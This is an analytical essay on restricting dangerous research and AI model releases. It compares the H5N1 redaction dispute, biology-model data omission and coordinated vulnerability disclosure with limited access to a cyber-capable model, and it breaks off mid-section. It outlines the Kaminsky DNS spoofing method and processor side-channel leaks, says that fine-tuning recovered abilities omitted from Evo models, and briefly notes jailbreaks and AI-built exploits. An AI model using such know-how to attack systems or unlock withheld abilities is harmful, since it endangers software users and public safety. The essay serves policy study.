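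In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that nuclear secrecy mainly kept the public out of a political debate. When *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish his article, the government sued.

American courts almost never block publication in advance, but Judge Robert Warren did so in March. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom to publish, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government might lead to a nuclear war. This argument is strong if an injunction can keep the information secret.

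The injunction could not keep the hydrogen bomb's design secret, because it bound only *The Progressive* and the publicity gave other people a reason to look for the same information. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports with similar details on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator, which a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed in September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

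The government had far more legal power in 1979 than Breit had in 1940, but it achieved much less. Breit had the agreement of almost everyone who could produce the information he wanted withheld. By 1979 a determined amateur could produce such information, and there were too many amateurs to take to court.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

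In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar with a hybrid virus that did not kill the ferrets. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*, so each paper had to cross a border, which caused trouble later.

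#### The advice to redact

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had considered similar questions in 2005, when it approved full publication of research on the 1918 Spanish flu virus. Its chair, Paul Keim, later had some regrets about that decision and wished the board had spent longer on it, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

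This time the members unanimously recommended redaction. The journals would publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments. The board's explanation is among the official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so they could prepare for this to happen in nature, and they could do that without knowing how to produce the virus. The board called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

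The recommendation to redact the papers was only advice. Gottron and Shea point out that the US health department had no authority over journals and had already failed to talk one out of publishing a paper on botulinum toxin in 2005. Under a 1985 policy, fundamental research stays open unless the government classifies it. *Nature* and *Science* nevertheless agreed in principle to redact the papers. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports their one condition, that the government develop a way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

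In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers also agreed to suspend experiments of this kind for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. The pause prevented new dangerous results during the debate, but it didn't settle what to do with the two existing papers.

#### Why vetted scientists never received the details

Under the board's plan, the public would get a redacted paper and vetted scientists would get the full one. When the government announced the plan in December 2011, officials were still "working to establish a mechanism" for giving scientists the full paper.

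In February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under strict security, then tried to work out how selective sharing would operate. Somebody would have to decide who qualified, run the system, send the details securely to laboratories worldwide and make sure they stayed confidential. The participants could not see how to do any of this quickly.

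They also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used familiar techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably guess what was missing. Withholding the details could also harm pandemic preparations. Under an international framework from 2011, countries that supply flu viruses for research are supposed to share in the benefits. If the United States kept the results to itself, Gottron and Shea explain, some of these countries might become less willing to send samples. Those at the meeting concluded that redaction was not viable for the two papers, and they favoured full publication once the public better understood the research and experts had reviewed its safety.

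Few people had anticipated that export law would make matters worse. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, but Alice Gast, who had helped lead an expert panel on these laws, explained in NPR's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. Once Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to limit who could read their papers, both American and Dutch controls took effect.

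By agreeing to withhold the details from the public, the researchers had made it legally difficult to share them with anyone abroad. When the NSABB met again in March, its international guests needed export licences from both governments to read the revised papers. They received printed copies, which they had to return.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that the government had led members to expect a way to share the details with people who needed them. At the second meeting, officials told them this was impossible, so the board could recommend publishing only everything or nothing. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports his view that this was a major factor in what happened next.

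#### The reversal

On 29 and 30 March the board reversed its position. All 18 voting members supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

Members had received new information since the autumn, including revised manuscripts, unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out how differently they interpreted it:

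| | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could Fouchier's paper soon help someone cause harm? | No, it did not appear to | Yes, "immediately and directly" |
| Was his virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets? | Apparently not | Apparently yes |
| Would the data help public health? | Possibly, by improving surveillance and preparation for a pandemic | Perhaps eventually, but existing surveillance was poorly equipped to use them |

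The disagreement was mostly about facts. Eighteen experts read the same paper, questioned the man who wrote it and received the same briefing, but still could not agree on how dangerous his virus was. AI developers have no reason to expect their own expert panels to agree more readily on how dangerous a model is.

Gottron and Shea note that the board never said how it had weighed the different factors, so it is also unclear how much the new evidence mattered. The evidence may have changed the board's mind, or the lack of a sharing system may have led it to recommend publishing a paper it might still have preferred to redact. Imperiale's account suggests that both played a part. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a letter to the government that the review process had been flawed.

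*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The proposal to redact them had delayed publication by a few months, but neither was redacted. No known attack or outbreak has followed from either, although this is weak evidence about a risk that the board thought was unlikely but catastrophic.

#### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier had to deal with the Dutch government before he could publish. According to NPR, officials wanted to act before he formally submitted the revised paper, because once he did, *Science* would have a constitutional right in the United States to print it. According to a timeline from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the American debate had surprised them, and they saw an export licence as the only tool available.

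Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A government spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest, arguing that his work was basic science and therefore exempt, and received the licence in late April 2012.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus, challenged the principle in court. In September 2013 a district court agreed with the government that he had needed a licence. An appeal court annulled this ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Erasmus had already received the licence and so had nothing to appeal against.

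Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on a biosecurity code for Dutch scientists, discussed the outcome of Fouchier's case in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). After nearly four years, the main question was still open because the appeal court had not decided whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence for it. Another researcher who objected to the requirement would have to sue before applying for a licence. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court had said whether a scientist would need a licence to publish in a Dutch journal, which people abroad could read within minutes.

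The Dutch government also refused to set up a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult about dual-use research. It thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise, but van der Bruggen objected that neither was independent.

#### Deciding earlier

The NSABB complained that it had received the problem too late. It wanted institutions to identify dangerous research early on, rather than when a paper is ready for publication. American policy has since moved in this direction by concentrating on which experiments the government pays for:

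- In March 2012 the US government introduced regular reviews of the research it funded on certain dangerous pathogens.
- In February 2013 the health department adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.
- In October 2014 the government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause covered influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS.
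- In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a special review for such proposals.
- In May 2024 it announced a broader policy that would take effect a year later.
- On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they missed the deadline.

These measures make a dispute like Fouchier's less likely because some of the riskiest experiments won't be done. They help little when an experiment produces a dangerous result that nobody predicted. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's team was surprised by how well its experiment worked. After a surprise like that, officials would still need a secure way to share sensitive results, which the board called essential in 2012.

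### The botulinum sequence

In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison, in a sample from a sick baby. Existing antitoxins did not appear to work against it, so the scientists withheld its genetic sequence until an effective antitoxin was available. The journal's editors agreed to this after consulting federal officials.

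This embargo was better designed than the plan for H5N1. It withheld only the sequence, so doctors still learned that the toxin existed. It also had a testable condition for ending. Once doctors could treat the poisoning, publishing the sequence would be much less dangerous. Nobody had set such a condition for the H5N1 papers, so even a working system for sharing them would not have settled when to publish the withheld parts.

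The embargo ended after government researchers tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it after all. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Its sequence became public, but the condition for publishing it had apparently been met from the beginning.

I don't think this makes the original decision unreasonable, since the scientists acted on what their tests showed at the time. But withholding information makes mistakes harder to find. When fewer laboratories can examine a discovery, it may take longer for one of them to notice that it is less dangerous than it looked. The same is true of an AI model that only a handful of partners can test.

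### What carries over to AI models

The cases differ in what the public could still learn and in whether anybody could get the rest.

| Case | What the public got | What was missing | Who could get the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fission research from 1940 | Papers that Breit's committee considered harmless | New results with a possible military use | A limited number of physicists |
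| H5N1 under the plan of December 2011 | The finding that the virus could adapt to mammals | Methods and other experimental details | Vetted scientists, through a system that nobody built |
| Botulinum toxin in 2013 | The discovery of the toxin | Its genetic sequence | The discoverers, and others once an antitoxin worked |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | A model with strong safeguards | Help with writing attack code and with most biology research tasks | Vetted users of Mythos 5.2 |

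#### Recall

The NSABB could change its mind in March 2012 because it had first recommended withholding. If it had recommended full publication in December 2011, reversing that later would have been useless. This is a good reason to be cautious about releasing anything that cannot be recalled, including model weights.

Irreversibility is a weaker reason for keeping a hosted model from the public than for withholding its weights, because the developer can still switch the model off, although customers keep the answers they have received. A developer can therefore reasonably give the public access to a hosted model on evidence that would not justify publishing its weights, as long as it is prepared to withdraw that access.

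#### Silence

Anthropic did not keep Mythos Preview secret, so nobody had to infer its existence from missing publications, as Flerov did with the American atomic bomb project. By announcing the model, Anthropic also showed every rival what such a model could do. Much of what Szilard wanted to hide in 1939 was similar knowledge of what was possible.

The NSABB accepted the same disadvantage with H5N1 because governments needed the warning. The same argument applies to software, because the people who maintain it will not prepare unless they know that attackers may soon find flaws much faster. Complete secrecy probably wouldn't last long anyway. If a company stopped publishing on a subject while its partners suddenly repaired hundreds of old flaws, competitors could guess the reason.

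An AI developer can hide how it built a model. As with the carbon measurement, this may be worth more than hiding the model's existence, but only while competitors lack the same knowledge. The *Progressive* case shows how secrecy can fail when others already have it.

#### Selective sharing

AI developers are in a much better position to limit access to selected users than the US government was in 2011. They already have customer accounts and contracts, and with hosted access they never have to hand over the model. Officials working on H5N1 would have had to send out the details of the research and trust hundreds of readers to keep them confidential.

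The harder questions from Geneva, such as who qualifies for access and who decides, remain unanswered. Export law can also still interfere with access across borders, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026. In the H5N1 case, the board's compromise was sensible in principle but depended on a system that officials had only promised. This suggests that a developer should have its vetting system and any necessary licences ready before it announces a restriction.

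#### Redacting the training data

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model from the start. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, which it released in February 2025. Evo 2 learned from the DNA of a huge range of organisms, and biologists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to design new sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants, out of the training data, and the model performs poorly on these viruses, as intended. They published everything else, including the weights.

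This is close to what the NSABB first proposed for H5N1, in that the public gets the useful part without the dangerous details. Unlike a redacted paper, Evo 2 has no complete version, so thieves cannot steal the missing ability and jailbreaks cannot unlock it. But a vaccine researcher with an excellent reason to study these viruses also has no full version to apply for.

The bigger problem is that other people can add the omitted data later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* discusses the first Evo model, whose developers had left out the same viruses. The Center knew of no technical obstacle to adding them at a fraction of the original cost, provided that the data were available. Less than a month after the release, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.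 These viruses are useful in gene therapy, so the work was not alarming in itself, but it showed how easily an outsider could work around the omission. Researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses and recovered part of the missing ability.

Specialised biological models are also fairly cheap to build from scratch. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein shapes, would cost about $10,000, and cites a figure of about $63 million for GPT-4. Somebody with the skill to misuse a biological model may well be able to afford to train one.

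Leaving out data would therefore protect better if the developer also kept the weights private. Outsiders could then fine-tune the model only if the developer offered this as a service, and the developer could check their data. But if the Arc Institute had kept Evo 2's weights private, it would have given up much of what made the model useful to other scientists, who often want to inspect and adapt a model themselves.

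The method also works only if developers can separate the dangerous subject from the useful ones. The DNA of viruses that infect animals and plants is a reasonably clear category, and a model can learn a great deal of biology without it. Computer security has no comparable category, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

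## Setting a deadline: how vulnerability disclosure is coordinated

A developer that decides what to withhold must also decide for how long. The scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence waited for a working antitoxin. Security researchers usually set a deadline as well, because the company that has to fix a software flaw may otherwise have little reason to hurry.

### From private report to public advisory

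The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, helps researchers report flaws to the companies or volunteers who make the software, known as vendors. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the phases of a typical case:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor a description of the flaw. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if many vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can help.
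2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
3. The vendor develops and tests a fix, usually a patch, which is a small change to the software. The finder may check that it works.
4. The vendor or coordinator gives the flaw an identification number, so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. In cases that CERT/CC handles, the people involved also see a draft of the advisory, the notice that will tell the public about the flaw.
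5. They publish the advisory, ideally when the patch comes out.
6. Users install the patch.

The danger often increases between the last two steps. A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can often work out what the flaw was by looking at which lines of code changed. Security researchers call the delay before users install a patch the "patch gap".

Before publishing a flaw, CERT/CC tells people it trusts who can contribute to a solution. They can include vendors whose own products are unaffected and operators of important infrastructure at risk. But a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw and as the embargo gets longer.

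### The dispute over secrecy

In the 1990s many vendors wanted researchers to report flaws privately and say nothing in public until a patch was ready. Researchers complained that some vendors then did nothing for months. Supporters of full disclosure preferred to publish everything immediately, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq, so that users could protect themselves and public embarrassment would push the vendor to fix the flaw. But criminals also read the list and could exploit flaws before a patch was ready.

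CERT/CC had a reputation for secrecy. Cooper, who ran another mailing list, NTBugtraq, told GovTech there was a constant belief that CERT/CC "knew of things but never told anyone other than the vendor". SecurityFocus, a company that favoured full disclosure, sometimes published a working exploit while people were still trying to contact the vendor.

In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that, as a compromise, it would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this limit. CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and it allows longer for changes to technical standards or the core of an operating system. It considers 45 days already difficult for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

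Its main argument for publishing unrepaired flaws is that if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, the people who find them often feel they have to publish everything themselves to make a vendor act. A deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw, and it gives an impatient researcher a reason to wait, since the vendor cannot delay publication forever. Deadlines settled much of the dispute, although people still disagreed about how long they should be.

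Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, started in July 2014 and made 90 days the best-known disclosure deadline. At first it published a flaw as soon as a patch was available or the 90 days ran out. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, which angered Microsoft and did little for users. The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

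In 2020, Project Zero began waiting the full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even if the vendor patched it sooner. Security Magazine reports that the change was meant to encourage more thorough patches and give users time to install them. A year later, Willis (2021) announced Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Vendors still had 90 days to patch a flaw, but if they met the deadline, Project Zero held back the technical details until 30 days after the patch. A patch on day 47 therefore meant publication on day 77. Vendors had only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw.

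In July 2025 Project Zero said it would publicly name the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice was partly for companies that build their products from other people's software. A phone maker, for example, may take months to pass on a patch that its chip supplier has already written, and with the notice it knows to expect one.

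### Whether deadlines work

Economists say vendors need pressure because a vendor pays for the patch, but its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) modeled this problem mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the model, a vendor left to itself usually releases a patch later than would be best for society, and a shorter period of secrecy makes it release the patch sooner.

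In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora et al. (2010) looked for this effect in combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. They compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the public knew about them. At any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had published.

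The study was observational. Researchers may have been more likely to publish certain kinds of flaw, which vendors might have patched faster anyway. The study also measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of it.

Project Zero's record is better evidence about the threat of disclosure. ZDNet's *Google Project Zero* (2019) reports that, of 1,434 flaws from February 2015 to July 2019, vendors fixed 1,224 within 90 days and another 174 in the grace period, or 97.5% in total. There is no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, but the cluster of patches in the last two weeks suggests that the deadline mattered.

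The figures for 2026 in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* are somewhat worse. By 3 November, 46 of that year's reports were at least 90 days old. Vendors had fixed 37 of these flaws within the 90 days and three more within the following 14. The other six were still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. The sample is small, but it suggests that Google also has difficulty meeting the deadlines.

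Faster patches are useful only if publication doesn't cause more harm than they prevent. In *Before We Knew It*, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) studied attacks before and after disclosure, using data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They looked for the first appearance of files that exploited known flaws, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by up to 100,000 times.

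This seems to support secrecy, but the study can't separate the effects of disclosure from those of the patch, which usually comes out at about the same time. The 312 days also count against secrecy, because users spent most of a year exposed to attacks they had never heard of. Before disclosure, a few attackers could use these flaws against chosen targets, while afterwards many more could use them against anyone who hadn't installed the patch.

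An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang (2006), *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, tried to separate the effect of patches from that of publication. It used honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attacks. Attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined after a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, but fell after a vendor patched one that was already public. A patch can therefore reveal a flaw to attackers even if nobody publishes an explanation.

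### The DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious weakness in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Most people's computers send their DNS requests to a server called a resolver, which gets the address from other servers and stores a copy for later.

A resolver would accept an answer that carried the same identification number as its question. There were only 65,536 possible numbers, so an attacker could send many forged answers and hope that one matched before the real answer arrived. Engineers had known this for years but worried less than they should have, because an attacker who failed normally had to wait until the resolver's stored copy of the real answer expired before trying again.

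Kaminsky's trick was to ask about names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The resolver had no stored answer for these names, so each question started a new race. The forged answer could also include a false address for the server in charge of all of example.com. An attacker needed to win only once, which could take seconds, to redirect everybody who used that resolver, for instance to a fake version of their bank's website.

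The flaw was in the design of DNS, so many vendors' products had it. Kaminsky contacted Paul Vixie, a leading DNS engineer, and on 31 March 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. They agreed that the vendors would all release patches on the same day, since the first patch might otherwise expose the other vendors' customers.

Their patch made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, a second number that an attacker would have to guess. This made the attack thousands of times harder without removing the weakness in DNS. It also revealed little about Kaminsky's trick, because random ports help against any attack that depends on guessing.

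Microsoft, Cisco and other vendors released their patches on 8 July. Kaminsky asked researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August, which would give administrators about a month to install the patches. Some experts doubted that he had found anything new, so he told a few of them the details in confidence.

The details of the flaw stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a largely correct guess. The security company Matasano, where somebody already knew the details, then posted a full explanation. It soon took the post down, but other people had copied it. Working attack code was public within days, and before the end of the month attackers had used the flaw on an AT&T server in Texas to redirect some Google users to a fake page.

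The embargo still served its main purpose, because it lasted for months while the vendors wrote their patches and failed only when the patches just had to be installed. By then, far more people than the original 16 knew about the flaw or knew enough to guess it.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by starting on instructions before confirming that a program needs them and is allowed to run them. If either check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in a small, fast memory called the cache. A program can detect these traces by timing how long it takes to read different pieces of data, and use them to work out information it should not be able to see.

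Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's protected memory, mainly on Intel processors. Spectre let an attacker make other programs leak their data, and it affected nearly every modern processor. Both were especially worrying for cloud companies, whose customers share machines.

Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology in Austria, independently found some of the same flaws later that year. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report. Project Zero made an exception to its deadline, one of only two by mid-2019, according to Mayersen's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*.

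They needed the extra time because nobody could replace the world's processors. Makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to work around the flaws, which sometimes made computers slower. Much of this work was hard to hide. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the operating system handles memory without properly explaining why. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's processors were not vulnerable to the attacks this change would prevent, which gave readers a strong hint about the cause.

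The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January. Researchers began to reproduce it, and the companies published the details on 3 January, six days early.

Many people then discovered they had been left out of the group. Large cloud companies had prepared for months, while smaller competitors learned about the flaws from the news and had to pool what they could find out. Developers of the OpenBSD operating system complained that nobody had told them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had initially kept the companies that distribute Linux from working together, so they duplicated effort.

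Intel also told the US government nothing before the leak, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had told some Chinese customers. When members of Congress demanded an explanation, Intel answered that it had told only companies that could help protect users, and that it knew of no attacks. This is a reasonable rule for keeping a group small, but it leaves out those who must install a fix they did not help write. CERT/CC, which coordinates such cases, also had no advance notice. Its first advisory recommended replacing the processor, advice it later withdrew.

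Even seven months was too short for some of the repairs. Intel's early update against one form of Spectre made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January the company advised customers to stop installing it.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay secret for a few months. This was never certain. Mayersen cites a study of more than 4,300 flaws in which 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. AI has made the assumption much weaker, because many people can now point similar models at the same code.

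According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, security researcher Himanshu Anand was the eleventh person in six weeks to report a flaw that let customers of an online shop buy things for free, when he reported it in April 2026. He also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in half an hour. Google's *Expanding Transparency* counts 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of this increase must come from people sending more reports, so it does not mean that any given flaw is 15 times as likely to have a second finder.

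Embargoes have also started to fail faster. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had found the same type of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. That May, a participant in a mailing-list discussion on Openwall (2026) was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with a language model, assuming that others could easily find them too.

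On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped its "90+30" policy. It now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has a patch, and will shorten the deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has also ended the grace period. Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate over each one.

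Three days later Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws that its Claude models find. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gave vendors 90 days, with a possible 14-day extension. For reports from 1 January 2027, vendors will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. OpenAI, by contrast, had left timelines open-ended by default in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), because its models might find complicated flaws that took longer to repair.

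Project Zero and Anthropic disagree on two points. Anthropic will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, while Project Zero thinks this gives users a false sense of security because attackers can study the patch immediately. Anthropic also gives vendors less time to fix severe flaws. Project Zero objects that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. This is true, but attackers can do more damage with a severe flaw, which is a good reason to fix it first. The objection makes more sense for Project Zero, which reports only fairly serious flaws.

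Vendors will have to work much faster to meet the new deadlines. Of the 57 flaws from 2026 that Project Zero listed as fixed by 3 November, vendors had fixed only 19 within 30 days, and the median time to a fix was 42 days. But they had 90 days, so some may have had no reason to hurry. The volunteers behind FreeType, a program that displays fonts, fixed each of its four flaws within four days.

Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening its deadlines would expose unrepaired flaws and might make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones, so Project Zero phased in the shorter deadlines. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins worries that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". A deadline can make a vendor give a flaw higher priority, but volunteer maintainers may not have time to fix it any sooner.

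### Flaws and capabilities

Coordinated disclosure has worked best when an identifiable person or organization can fix the flaw, the fix removes the danger, only a few people know about the flaw before it is fixed, and the finder can credibly threaten to publish. The flaws that a model such as Mythos Preview finds mostly meet these conditions. Each program usually has a maintainer who can write a patch, and Anthropic can keep the report private until a deadline.

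The threat of publication is hard to maintain mainly because there are so many flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629. Later that month, it gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline. This was considerate, but maintainers who expect extensions have less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

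No vendor can patch a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The developer can add safeguards to its own model but not to a competitor's, and each software maintainer can repair only their own program. Jailbreaks are closer to ordinary flaws, because a developer can often block one after learning about it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed that AI developers privately tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them, much as security researchers do with vendors.

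An AI developer that waits to release a model until software is safe from it also has no obvious point at which to stop waiting. Maintainers can repair every flaw that today's model finds, but programmers will write new ones, and a better model will find old ones that this one missed. The DNS patch and the changes for Spectre were also incomplete, but engineers at least knew which weakness they were trying to fix.

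Keeping the group small matters less for a hosted model than for a software flaw, because the partners never hold the weights. A careless partner could leak the flaws it had found, but not the model. The restriction is more likely to lose its value because another company builds an equally capable model, just as a second researcher might find the same flaw, and choosing partners carefully does nothing to prevent that.

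The threat of publication is the hardest part to reproduce. Project Zero can pressure Microsoft because Project Zero controls the publication date and Microsoft has to fix the flaw. An AI developer that restricts its own model controls the release date and also has to build the safeguards. It could announce a general release date, which might encourage software maintainers to prepare. But if the safeguards weren't ready by then, releasing the model would be reckless, so maintainers would reasonably expect a delay.

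## Estimating how much time a restricted release buys

A developer that restricts a model without setting a release date can still estimate whether the wait is worthwhile. It needs to know how quickly defenders repair the flaws the model finds and how soon attackers will get a similar model from another source. If repair is slow and attackers get a similar model soon, most of the flaws will still be open when they do. By December 2026, selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview for more than seven months, long enough to compare estimates of both with what had happened.

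### Repairs under Project Glasswing

Partners in Project Glasswing use Mythos Preview on their own software. Anthropic also uses it, along with other Claude models, to scan open-source software. Anthropic publishes running totals only for the open-source work. The May figures below come from its first public tally and from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The November figures come from Anthropic's updated dashboard.

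| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch still rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

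After the May update, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the data seemed fishy. Many of the reports were only weeks old at the time, so a low figure was not very surprising. The November figure is harder to explain this way.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is the programme's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, its public list of individual findings, and 15 of them were new since early September. The dashboard shows 629 fixes, and it is unclear why the ledger shows so many fewer. Garrity's own search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low.

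Garrity also found about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates. These mostly show that the models reported the same flaw more than once, though Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. If a flaw was already known, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn instead, and only 419 entries were withdrawn, some for other reasons. Other people did find some of the flaws first. An earlier VulnCheck post describes one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

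Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws. Garrity thinks this undermines the claim that the model is dangerous, but it is weak evidence, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if maintainers had repaired them before attackers learned of them.

### What a well-staffed team can do

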